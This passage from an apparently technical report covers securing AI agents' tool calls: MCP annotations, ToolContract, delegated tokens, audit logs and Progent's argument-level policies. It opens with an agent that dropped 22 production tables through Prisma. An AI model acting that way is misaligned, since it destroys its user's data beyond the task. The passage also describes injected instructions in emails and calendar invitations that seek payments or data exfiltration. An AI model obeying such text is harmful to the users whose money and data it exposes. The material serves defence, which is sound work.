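Three months later, another agent wiped a production database with a command that didn't look like a deletion. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer had given Claude Opus 5 access to a personal project's live Supabase database so it could repair the database's structure. On 28 July, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database toolkit Prisma that compares versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma may use a disposable "shadow database", which it empties at the start of each run. The agent entered the production database's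 address as the shadow database's address, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

In the part of the Reddit post that the AI Incident Database quotes, the developer confirms that Claude Code wiped the database within ten minutes but doesn't mention the command or the number of tables. Will Madden (2026), who writes for Prisma, supports the explanation in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. He confirms that the older version empties a shadow database without asking, and that on services like Supabase the developer has to supply the shadow database's address by hand. He was promoting a new version without shadow databases, but also describing a serious flaw in his own company's product. None of these accounts establishes why the agent used the production database's address, so the idea that it mistook production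 for a test database is an inference from the result.

Railway's 48-hour delay would not have helped in this case because it protects a volume from deletion, and Prisma removed tables inside a database that was not itself deleted. A login without permission to drop tables would have stopped the command, though it might also have prevented some of the repairs the developer wanted.

Madden argues that warnings work badly on agents, partly because the error message often includes the option that overrides the warning. The new Prisma 8 has no command for resetting a database. It also won't run a planned change unless the database is at the exact version the change was written for, which should catch many cases where the address is wrong. But Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the production password from opening its own connection. Prisma therefore plans a service that makes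 the changes itself, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs permission to modify the production database.

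## What a tool definition declares: MCP and ToolContract

Railway's documentation warned that `volumeDelete` was permanent, but a model often has to choose tools from their definitions alone. MCP gives those definitions a common form. When Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the current revision on 28 July, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries, so what a definition can declare affects many tools.

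### The fields of an MCP tool definition

An online shop that offered its refund tool through MCP could define it like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "title": "Issue a refund",
  "description": "Refund an order that was lost or arrived damaged.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{6}$" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 },
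      "reason": { "enum": ["lost", "damaged"] },
      "photo_id": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "refund_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["refund_id"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": false,
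    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

The name, description and input schema do the same jobs as in any tool definition, while the optional `title` is a label for people.

This input schema accepts a six-digit order number, an amount above zero, one of two reasons and, optionally, a photo number. It rejects anything else. For tools that take no arguments, such as `list_my_open_tickets`, the previous revision of Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended a schema that accepts only an empty object. With that schema, the request fails the check if the model adds a customer number. The optional output schema describes the result, which for the refund tool is a refund number.

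Since July, developers have been able to express more in both schemas. According to Model Context Protocol's announcement of the release candidate, input schemas can now include conditions. The shop could therefore require a photo number whenever the reason is "damaged". Schemas can also refer to definitions stored elsewhere. Software that checks schemas must not fetch outside addresses automatically, presumably because a hostile schema could make it contact an attacker's server.

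Errors take two forms. An unknown tool name or invalid arguments can produce a protocol error with the code -32602, according to Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, part of the official Python library. If the tool runs and fails, perhaps because the payment company refuses the refund, the server should return an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. Otherwise the model could not see the failure and correct itself, according to a comment in the Go project's MCP code. Neither form has a dedicated field for whether a retry is safe.

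A server can also pause a call to request input from the user. It returns a result of type `input_required` containing the question, and the client, the part of the host that connects to the server, repeats the original call with the answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran, Supabase's head of product, says in the Model Context Protocol announcement that this will let the company's tools confirm a query that would delete data. That would improve on the set-up in the General Analysis demonstration, but the answer reaches the server through the client, so the server has to rely on the client to get it from a person.

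### What the annotations are worth

The annotations at the end of the definition are optional labels for how a tool behaves. There are four besides the display title, and Model Context Protocol (2026) reviewed them in a March blog post.

| Annotation | Question | If the developer omits it | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip confirmation if the answer is yes |
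| `destructiveHint` | Might it destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Is repeating the same call harmless? | No | Retry after a failure if the answer is yes |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes | Treat its output as possibly hostile |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. A client should assume that a tool without annotations makes changes, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with external systems. Many servers provide no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

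The refund tool is hard to label because none of the four labels covers whether someone can undo a call. A refund only adds an entry to the shop's accounts, so a developer could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false, even though the shop may never get the money back.

A bigger problem is that the server's owner writes the labels. If a stranger's server labeled `delete_file` as read-only, a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would delete the file without asking. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, from the official C# library, extends the warning even to descriptive properties such as the title.

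Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

Ignoring every label from an untrusted server may go slightly too far. The danger is in labels that lead a client to skip a check. A label that marks a tool as destructive does little harm even if it is wrong, because it only adds a confirmation.

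An organisation that runs its own servers behind a login can reasonably use its own annotations in policy, for instance by requiring approval for every call to a tool marked destructive. But most clients trust a server simply because it has been installed. Annotations also have no effect unless some software reads them. A `destructiveHint` on Railway's `volumeDelete` would have made no difference at PocketOS, because the agent sent its request with `curl`, not through an MCP client.

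Labels on individual tools also don't capture risks that come from combining tools, such as Willison's lethal trifecta. By March, developers had filed five proposals for new annotations, several of which would help a client detect such combinations. Model Context Protocol guidance is still to rely on network controls, sandboxing and other enforcement outside the labels for guarantees.

### Three levels of input checks

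Suppose the model requests a refund with "forty" as the amount. The schema requires a number, so any standard validator will reject the call. This check of type and format requires only the definition and the request.

Suppose the amount is 40, the reason is "damaged" and there is no photo number. Every value has the right type, but the shop's business rules require a photo for damaged goods. Since July, developers have been able to write a rule like this into the schema. More complicated rules still need ordinary code, and the shop will probably want to keep them in one place so that its website and its agent follow the same policy.

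The last level is consistency with current records. A request might include a valid order number, a sensible amount and a photo for an order that staff refunded yesterday. The schema contains none of the shop's orders, so only code that looks up the order can catch this. The code should also mark the order as refunded in the same database step as the check. Otherwise, two calls arriving together could both pass the check and trigger two refunds.

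The July revision gives servers more checks of this kind to do. It removed the protocol's own sessions, so a server that needs to track a shopping basket can return a `basket_id`, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls. This is the protocol's preferred approach because the model can see the identifier and use it across tools. But the model might pass the wrong identifier, so the server should check that the basket belongs to the signed-in customer.

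Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found this last check missing from `refuel_data`, a tool in tau2-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer-service jobs. The tool adds mobile data to a customer's phone line, and its description states that the line must be active. The researchers requested 40 gigabytes for a line that belonged to the customer but was suspended. The tool added the data, drafted a bill for $80 and returned a success message, because someone had disabled the code that checked the line's status.

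A call can pass all three levels and still be wrong. For example, a customer with two damaged orders may want her money back for one and a replacement for the other. If the model refunds the wrong order, no schema can detect the mistake, because the order number is valid, both orders qualify and the records don't show which one she meant. The shop could reduce this risk by showing her the item and the amount before it pays.

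### What ToolContract adds

An MCP definition describes a tool, but it doesn't record what an organisation approved. Gupta (2026), in *ToolContractGate*, proposes a second document for this, called a ToolContract, and a program that compares each call with it. The organisation keeps the contract, so the server's owner can't rewrite it. It has nine sections:

- identity and ownership
- required scopes, along with an audit class that ranks how sensitive the call is
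- limits, such as the largest request allowed
- behaviour, including whether the tool reads, writes or destroys data and whether a call needs confirmation
- compatible versions
- drift policy, which sets how seriously to treat each kind of mismatch
- provenance, which links the contract to an approved description of the API
- annotations in the same form as MCP's
- the input schema

The program then runs ten checks.

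| Check | It finds a problem if | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | No contract has the ID given in the request | Block |
| Version | The request uses a version outside the approved set | Block |
| Tool binding | The request names a different tool from the contract | Block |
| Scope | The caller lacks a required scope | Block |
| Input schema | The arguments don't fit the schema | Block |
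| Provenance | The approved API description was altered or missing at start-up | Block |
| Side effect | The request declares a stronger effect than the contract permits | Block |
| Confirmation | The contract requires confirmation and the request states there was none | Block |
| Payload limit | The request is too large | Warn |
| Audit class | The request declares a less sensitive class than the contract | Review |

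The four decisions are block, review, warn and allow. "Review" holds the call for a person to check, while "warn" lets it run. If several checks find problems, the strictest decision applies.

Gupta tested the program on 45 invented cases, 35 of them unsafe. It detected all 35, blocking 29, sending 3 to review and warning about 3, and it allowed all 10 safe cases. Checking the input schema alone detected only 8 of the unsafe cases. The other 27 had acceptable arguments but had other faults, such as naming the wrong tool or lacking a scope.

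The perfect score shows mainly that the code does what Gupta intended, because he wrote the unsafe cases to exercise the checks. "Detected" also includes three oversized requests that would go ahead with a warning. The 900 reported evaluations are the same 45 cases run under 20 settings, and none came from a real agent. Gupta acknowledges this and proposes replaying real tool traffic as the next test.

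The prototype also leaves rate limiting and enforcement to the host. Its limits section has a field for the maximum number of requests per second, but the program doesn't count requests, so the field is only metadata. Twenty modest refunds requested in one second would all get the same decision. The program only returns decisions, which the host has to enforce. Even a "block" comes with the web's standard status code for success, so a host that checked only that code would let the call through.

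Several checks also depend on values declared in the request itself. If a request declares no side effect, the program skips that comparison. The program doesn't treat a missing confirmation value as a refusal, and a value of "yes" doesn't prove that anyone approved the call. A trusted host needs to supply these values, because an injected instruction could change them if the model filled them in.

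Before relying on a program like this, an organisation could still run it in what Gupta calls shadow mode, where the program records the decision it would have made but allows every call. After a few weeks, the organisation would see how many ordinary requests the program would have blocked and how much work it would create for reviewers.

### When a tool changes after review

Version drift is any change to a tool's schema or behaviour that leaves reviewers' earlier approval out of date. A fairly harmless example is Railway's 48-hour delay, which changed what `volumeDelete` did but not its name.

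Schema changes are easier to catch. If the shop adds a required currency field to its refund tool, a request in the old form fails validation. ToolContract's version check also blocks any request that uses an unapproved version. When Gupta switched that check off, his program missed three cases.

A change in behaviour behind the same schema is harder to detect. Suppose `amount` used to mean cents, and a developer changes it to dollars. The model requests 4,000 as before, intending $40, and the customer receives $4,000. The name, schema and annotations haven't changed, so comparing definitions doesn't reveal the problem. Gupta describes a read-only tool that begins writing records, and acknowledges that his program would let the call through.

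The provenance check can miss changes to an API. Each contract stores a fingerprint of the file that describes the API, computed from its contents so that any edit produces a different value. The program compares fingerprints only when it starts. When Gupta edited a file while the program was running, the program's decisions stayed the same until he restarted it. The check also misses changes that an outside provider makes to its live service, because the fingerprint covers the organisation's approved copy of the description.

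Checking the file before every call would shorten the delay, but it would add work and wouldn't prove which version of the code was about to run. Gupta suggests publishing each version as a file that nobody can alter, then replacing the approved contract, fingerprint and schema together, but he hasn't tested this. The approach would suit a company's own tools better than a provider's, since a provider may change its service without issuing a new version number.

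MCP's new caching rules add another delay, because a server can now state how long a client may reuse its list of tools. This saves repeated requests, but in the meantime the client may offer the model an old definition of a tool that has already changed. As a precaution, a host could save the definition that reviewers approved, compare it with each new list and suspend the tool if the definition has changed. If a tool's behaviour changes but its definition does not, a company can find the change only by running the tool, preferably against a test account, and examining the result.

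### Tools that don't match their descriptions

From the start, some tools do not match their descriptions. In September 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues audited 34 tools from four benchmarks that test agents in simulated environments. They chose tools that were supposed to change something and compared the effects described with what the code did. For three of the benchmarks, they also ran the tools and compared the records before and after.

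They confirmed seven defects in tools and one problem in how a benchmark scores results. One defect was in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt-injection attacks. Its tool for updating a scheduled payment can make the payment repeat but can't stop it from repeating. An agent that tries to stop it still gets a message that the update worked.

The oddest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records. When an agent tries to change a record, the software returns a success message, but no code makes the change. The benchmark's paper describes this deliberate simplification, but the agent is never told about it. The scoring code then accepts the success message as evidence. The published success rates for these tasks, as high as 71.33%, therefore measure only whether the agent sent the right request.

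A faulty tool can also let an agent get full marks for an action the tool should have refused. To test the case of the suspended phone line, the researchers built 1,120 runs in which the agent added data to the line. The benchmark gave every run full marks, but every run failed once the researchers repaired the tool so that it refused. None of the benchmark's own reference solutions adds data to a suspended line, so the result doesn't show that any published score is wrong.

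The researchers eventually covered all 25 tools in AgentDojo that change its data, and at least 5 didn't match their descriptions. We can't treat that as a rate for business software, because AgentDojo is a single benchmark and some simplification is normal in benchmarks. Even for AgentDojo, the figure is probably an underestimate, because the automatic checker couldn't test three of the tools and missed most of the faults that the researchers planted in other trials. Most of the original defects were found by reading the source code.

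I think the audit matters for company tools mainly because none of these mismatches required a dishonest developer, so even a trusted server's labels can be wrong. Reading the changed record back would have exposed several of the defects, and a company can run the same check on its own tools before giving them to an agent.

### Inferring preconditions and effects automatically

Writing a contract for every tool takes time, and someone has to update it whenever the tool changes. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested whether models could write part of the contract. For each of 100 invented tools, a model had to infer the preconditions (what must be available before the call) and the effects (what becomes available afterwards), and label the risk.

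Documentation was enough for the preconditions but not for the effects. With it, models averaged an F1 score of 1.00 on preconditions and 0.77 on effects. F1 falls when a model misses correct items or adds false ones, and a perfect score is 1. In one common error, models inferred that a calendar search produced a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one particular event.

Records of past calls, including the state before and after each one, mostly fixed this. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.98 on effects when it had both these records and the documentation. The researchers then used its contracts to show other models only the tool needed for the next step. These models completed 98.0% of tasks, compared with 99.0% using handwritten contracts and 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools.

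This was a favourable test. The tools were imaginary, their results were simulated, and the records came mostly from correct solutions to the benchmark's tasks. Real logs contain failures and rarely cover unusual cases. For example, a log of ordinary refunds might never include an order that staff had already refunded, so a model could easily miss the precondition that the order must not have been refunded before. The researchers also gave the models a fixed vocabulary for describing states, which a company would have to create.

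Models were weak at labelling risk. They got it right only 63% to 67% of the time in the main comparison, and did no better with documentation than with a short description. Babu and Iyer point out that risk depends on things outside the tool, including the user's intent, permissions and company policy. They recommend that people review the contracts, especially for tools that send, delete or share something. A model could reasonably draft the preconditions for `issue_refund`, but someone at the shop still has to decide how much it may pay out and who must agree.

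## Whose authority a call uses and what the log must show

Even a complete contract for `issue_refund` leaves open on whose behalf a particular call runs. At PocketOS, Railway's server received a valid token and had no way to tell whether its owner or an agent was using it. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources to work out what a system needs in order to know this at the time and prove it afterwards. They use the word principal for any person, organisation, agent or service whose authority matters to a call, and they sort principals into five layers:

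- Layer 0 is the human user, such as a customer who wants a refund.
- Layer 1 is the operator, which chooses the agent's tools and sets its policies. Here that is the shop.
- Layer 2 is the main agent, which plans the work and requests tools.
- Layer 3 is made up of sub-agents, to which the main agent passes parts of the job. One might check photos of damaged goods.
- Layer 4 is the tools and systems at the end of the chain, such as the refund API.

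No layer in this chain should have more authority than the layer above it. Layer 4 is awkward because a system the agent is allowed to use, such as an email inbox, can also contain injected instructions.

Surapani and colleagues treat the human user as the source of authority. This works well when a person asks an assistant to read her own calendar, but less well for refunds, because a customer has no authority to pay herself out of the shop's account. The shop supplies that authority, and the customer's identity only determines which orders the agent may refund. A refund tool's specification should therefore name both the shop as the source of authority and the customer whose orders may be refunded.

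### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its broad authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, which describes a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also tell the compiler where to save debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, although the user could not have changed that file directly.

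Surapani and colleagues describe how this could happen with agents. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment goes through.

The payment system had the caller's true identity but lacked the information that the user had authorised only reading, so stronger authentication would not have helped. Making the user supply her own permission along with the file name fixes the problem in the compiler. The problem is harder to fix in an agent because the harmful request arrives inside ordinary text, the model may respond to that text differently each time, and several programs share the authority.

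### Seven requirements for a call

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements, R1 to R7, and apply them to an example in which a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. A sub-agent finds a ticket for $847 and has permission to spend up to $1,500.

| Requirement | What it means for the flight |
|---|---|
| R1: Attribution | The payment company can verify the sub-agent and the chain of principals behind it |
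| R2: Explicit delegation | The permission states the purpose, destination, date and maximum price |
| R3: Narrowing | The sub-agent cannot spend more than $1,500 or book another destination |
| R4: Bounds on combined information | Little is at stake, because there is only one transaction |
| R5: Validity in time | If the user cancels midway, the permission to pay ends |
| R6: Enforcement at the call | A check outside the model compares the amount, destination and card owner before payment |
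| R7: Tamper-resistant audit | The user can trace the charge back to her own request |

The researchers offer the list for criticism and do not claim that it is complete. They advise a single organisation that runs one agent with a fixed set of tools to begin with R1, R6 and R7, because its chain of delegation is short.

R4 is the hardest requirement to meet. An assistant with access to a calendar, location data, email and contacts could infer a relationship that none of these reveals on its own. None of the ten families of mechanism in the review limits what an agent may learn by combining permitted tools. Limits on total spending are much easier to enforce, because software can add up the amounts.

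### One denied call, from instruction to record

The review follows one invented case throughout. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise this week's meetings. The system grants permission only to read that week's calendar. The agent requests the list of meetings, and the enforcement point allows the request.

One invitation contains an instruction for the assistant to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The host labels the invitation as untrusted content. The model then requests the salary from the human resources system. The enforcement point denies the call, both because the permission doesn't cover that system and because the request came from untrusted text. It also denies the model's request to send an email to the outside address.

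It then records the decision, with sensitive values removed, and links the record to the user's session. The user sees a readable account of the blocked email and can confirm the denial, narrow the request or approve it once.

The software did not have to recognise the sentence as an attack to deny either call. The narrow permission would have stopped both calls even without the "untrusted" label. The label would matter more if the user had asked the assistant to email the summary to her team, because sending email would then be part of the task. The permission could still limit the recipients, but it could not easily prevent a stray sentence in the invitation from ending up in the message. A worked example also can't show how often real software would correctly track which text influenced which argument.

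Where the check runs also affects the outcome. A check inside the email service receives a valid token and an outside address but no details of the task, so it must either refuse all outside email or allow this one. A check in the software that runs the agent has the task and the invitation, but a sub-agent can bypass it by calling the email service directly. Surapani and colleagues recommend using both checks.

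### Three ways to identify the caller

An API can apply these checks only to the identity it receives. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), criticises several common shortcuts and recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

| Credential | What the agent can reach | Whom the API's log identifies |
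|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Whatever the account permits, for every customer | The account, but neither the user nor the particular agent |
| The user's own token | Whatever the token lets the user do | The user, whether she or the agent acted |
| Short-lived delegated token | The operations and resources granted for the task | The user and the agent |

Several agents or users can share one service account, which is an account for software. This is easy to set up, but the log looks the same for every customer. Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform avoids some of this problem by giving an agent a verified service role, so every call can be traced to that role. According to Surapani and colleagues, the log still doesn't show who asked for the work.

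With the user's own token, an API can at least apply her ordinary permissions, so the agent cannot read records that she can't. But the agent then impersonates her. An investigator can't distinguish what she did from what the agent did, and she may reasonably deny having authorised it. (Railway's narrower token levels would have reduced what the PocketOS agent could reach, but would not have added the agent's name.)

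A delegated token avoids both problems. With OAuth's token exchange, the host presents proof of the user's identity and the agent's identity to an authorisation server, which issues a new token for a particular API. For the refund tool, the contents might be:

```json
{
  "sub": "customer-4127",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "refund-api",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "refund", "order_id": "718203", "max_amount": 40 }
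  ],
  "iat": 1791370500,
  "exp": 1791370800
}
```

Here `sub` identifies the customer, `act` identifies the agent acting for her, and `aud` identifies the API that should accept the token. The last two lines give the issue and expiry times in seconds, five minutes apart. The details in the middle use an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests. An ordinary scope might be just "create refunds", whereas this token permits one refund on one order. The shop's server signs the token, and the signature supplies the shop's authority to pay and prevents the model from changing the amount.

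A thief could still use the token until it expired. NIST points to a standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the caller to prove that it has a private key as well. But no token can establish that the customer wanted a refund and not a replacement. Adopting MCP also doesn't by itself put the user's name in the token. MCP's authorisation rules cover the step from client to server and, as Surapani and colleagues note, don't pass on the human sponsor's identity.

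### Passing work to another agent

Suppose the shop lets its main agent refund lost or damaged orders up to $100. In customer 4127's session, the agent's permission covers only her orders. The agent passes the payment to one sub-agent, which may refund up to $40 on order 718203, and the photo to another, which may only read that photo. Even if text in the photo fools the second sub-agent, it still has no permission to pay anyone.

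In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of the permissions along its chain, leaving out any that have expired. If the three permissions leading to the payment are C₁, C₂ and C₃, the sub-agent may do only what is in C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃. Its payment limit is therefore the smallest of the three, min($100, $100, $40) = $40. If somebody gave the sub-agent a $500 limit by mistake, its effective limit would still be $100.

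The rule works only if the chain begins with the party that has the authority. If it began with the customer's rights, no refund would be allowed, because she has no authority to issue one to herself.

Macaroons, a kind of token that predates today's agents, can enforce narrower permissions without the agent contacting the issuer each time. The issuer computes a code from a secret key and the token's contents. An agent that adds a restriction, such as "order 718203 only", computes a new code from the old code and the restriction, and passes on only the new code. The API, which shares the secret key, repeats the calculation to check the code. A sub-agent can add further restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove existing ones because it doesn't have the earlier code.

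This protection fails if the sub-agent can also read the main agent's original token, perhaps from a shared file. The API must also be able to interpret the restriction, and agents from different companies have no common vocabulary for describing tasks. In Bedrock's multi-agent feature, a collaborating agent runs under permissions that the service role already has, so the feature doesn't narrow authority in this way.

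Tallam built the core of a policy engine and reports that it narrowed authority correctly in every trial and made each decision in less than ten microseconds. The tests did not include a full system with live agents, so they don't measure the harder work of turning a request like "sort out my broken lamp" into the right permission.

Authority should end when the job ends, too. A short expiry time helps, but the host should also cancel any waiting calls when a user stops the work.

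### The fields of an audit record

Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They suggest that accountability may be absent from about three-quarters of deployments. This overstates the finding, because an organisation that could trace actions in every environment but one would still be excluded from the 28%. Surapani and colleagues also caution that such surveys may reflect commercial interests.

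The denied email from the calendar example shows what a useful record could contain.

| Field | Entry for the denied email | Question after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Call number and time | A unique number and a timestamp | Which entries in other logs belong to this call? |
| Task | Summarise this week's meetings | What did the person ask for? |
| Principals | User, operator, calendar assistant | For whom did the agent act, and through which other agents? |
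| Permission in force | Read one week of the calendar, with an expiry time | What was the agent allowed to do at that moment? |
| Tool and version | `email.send`, with its version number | Which code would have run? |
| Inputs | Outside address, with the message body removed | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Sources | Calendar invitation, untrusted | What had the model read that might have led to this? |
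| Decision | Deny, with the rule and any approver | Why did the call run or not run? |
| Result | None, because the call did not run | What changed in the other system? |

Most of these fields come from the review. The version number is worth adding because a tool can change after reviewers approve it. The call number lets an investigator match the task in the agent's log to the email service's record of what reached it.

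For calls that run, the logged result should include more than the tool's reply, because a tool can return a success message when nothing has changed, as the audit of MedAgentBench found. For a refund, the log should include the payment company's reference number and a later check that the payment exists.

The table has no field for the agent's own explanation. As with the PocketOS agent's account of its deletion, an explanation can be plausible without matching what led to the call. The agent may give a different explanation if asked again, and an injected instruction can shape what it says. An investigator can use the explanation as a lead, but the evidence should come from the enforcement point and the receiving system.

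A digital signature can prove that a key's holder delegated authority, but not that the person intended the particular action that followed. Surapani and colleagues regard proving intent as an open problem, because the call depends on how a model interprets what the person approved.

### Tampering, privacy and retention

An agent that can edit its own log can erase the evidence of a mistake or an attack. The agent's credentials should therefore give it no way to change or delete records. The log can also use a hash chain, in which software computes a short fingerprint from each record and the previous fingerprint:

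hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

If somebody alters record 50, fingerprint 50 no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the organisation should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a system that the attacker can't reach. The chain doesn't detect calls that nobody recorded or entries that were false when written.

An intact log can also mislead. An Enterprise Security Tech article on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its allies mentions compromised agents that approve payments while appearing legitimate in audit logs. The principals and permission in such a log would look normal, so an investigator would have to rely on the task and sources.

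Those are also the fields most likely to contain private material. If the salary request had gone through, a log that copied every result would have stored the salary. For many calls, it is enough to log a record number and the names of the fields returned. The log should never contain the token, since anyone who read the log could then use the token to make calls.

Personal data is difficult to delete from a log that nobody can alter. One approach is to encrypt the data and compute the log's fingerprints from the encrypted text. The organisation can later destroy the encryption key, which makes the data unreadable but leaves the chain of fingerprints intact. It still has to choose how long to keep its records. A customer may dispute a refund months later, and an investigator needs the agent's log and the payment log to cover the same dates. Surapani and colleagues say that the European Union's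 data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't specify how much of a delegation chain an organisation must keep to be accountable.

### What official texts require or advise

NIST has published advice and questions on agent identity but no specific requirements. In the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside organisations. They asked how to link an agent's identity to a person's, how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict the agent's actions, and how agents could log "their actions and intent" in a tamper-proof way. A tamper-proof log would prove that the model produced a given statement of intent, but not that the statement was accurate.

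*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of them and now takes comments on a rolling basis (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the paper used "AI".) The centre plans to produce a practice guide with worked implementations.

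In a separate NIST consultation on agent security, commenters widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*). The report summarizes their opinions and does not test whether the principles work.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published version 1.0 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia lists limits on tool access and a robust identity and permissions framework among the measures it advises. For agents from outside suppliers, Human Resources Online's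 *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* reports advice to look for identity tokens for each agent, narrowly scoped API keys and detailed logs of tool use. The advice may change, since the government calls the framework a living document in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI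 Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

A system in a listed field isn't always high-risk. Surapani and colleagues explain that the Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks that don't materially influence a decision, unless the system profiles people. The Act sets outcomes such as traceability and leaves the design to the provider, so it doesn't prescribe delegated tokens or hash chains. An ordinary shop's refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk class, so Article 12 would not require an audit record, but the shop would still need one to settle a dispute over who authorised a payment.

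## Limits on each call and on totals: Progent and ToolFence

A delegated token can restrict an agent to one refund of up to $40, but a person or program has to choose that restriction for each task and check every call against it. Progent and ToolFence are research systems that do both in software outside the agent's model. They check a call's arguments as well as the tool's name.

### Why a list of permitted tools is too coarse

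Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, and the agent has a tool named `send_money(recipient, amount)`. A list of permitted tools has to include `send_money`, or the agent can't do the job. But the list then also permits sending $100 to a stranger called Mallory, or $5,000 to BillPay. An attacker can therefore succeed by changing one argument in a call to a permitted tool.

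*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) compared the tools needed for the user's task with those needed for the attack in 629 task-attack combinations from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. In 524 combinations the attack needed an extra tool, in 85 it used only tools that the task already required, and 20 fitted neither case. A list that allowed exactly the tools each task required would stop the 524 attacks but none of the 85. Attacks that needed no extra tool were most common in banking, at 42 of 144 combinations.

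*PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) points out that an ordinary OAuth scope has the same gap, because it grants the transfer operation as a whole rather than a specific action such as "transfer $100 to Bob".

A good tool list is still worth having. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose hiding a high-risk tool until the task needs it and trusted evidence shows that someone has authorised it. An agent summarising an email would have no tool for sending one, so it couldn't follow an injected instruction to forward the email. They acknowledge that this doesn't stop an agent from passing bad arguments to a tool it is allowed to use.

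### Progent's rules

In Progent, a policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments, as Shi, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Progent*. A condition can require an exact value, compare numbers, or test whether a value is on a list or fits a text pattern. In simplified notation, a policy for the BillPay task might be:

```
forbid send_money when not (amount <= 100)
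allow  send_money when recipient == "BillPay"
```

Progent applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. A payment of $100 to BillPay therefore goes through. A payment of $150 to BillPay breaks the first rule, and a payment of $100 to Mallory matches neither rule, so Progent blocks both. Progent makes these decisions without using a language model. After a block, it can end the run, ask the user what to do, or return an error message so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

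Nobody can write such rules by hand for every possible request, so Progent uses a language model to write them. The model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside content.

The policy may then have to change. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to the user on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent now needs tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, a new policy can restrict posts to that name. But one of the messages contains an injected instruction to send the inbox to an outsider, which could fool the model that writes the policy into permitting the agent to send it.

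Progent deals with this by treating wider and narrower policies differently. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and let P′ be the policy that the model proposes next. Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, to check whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

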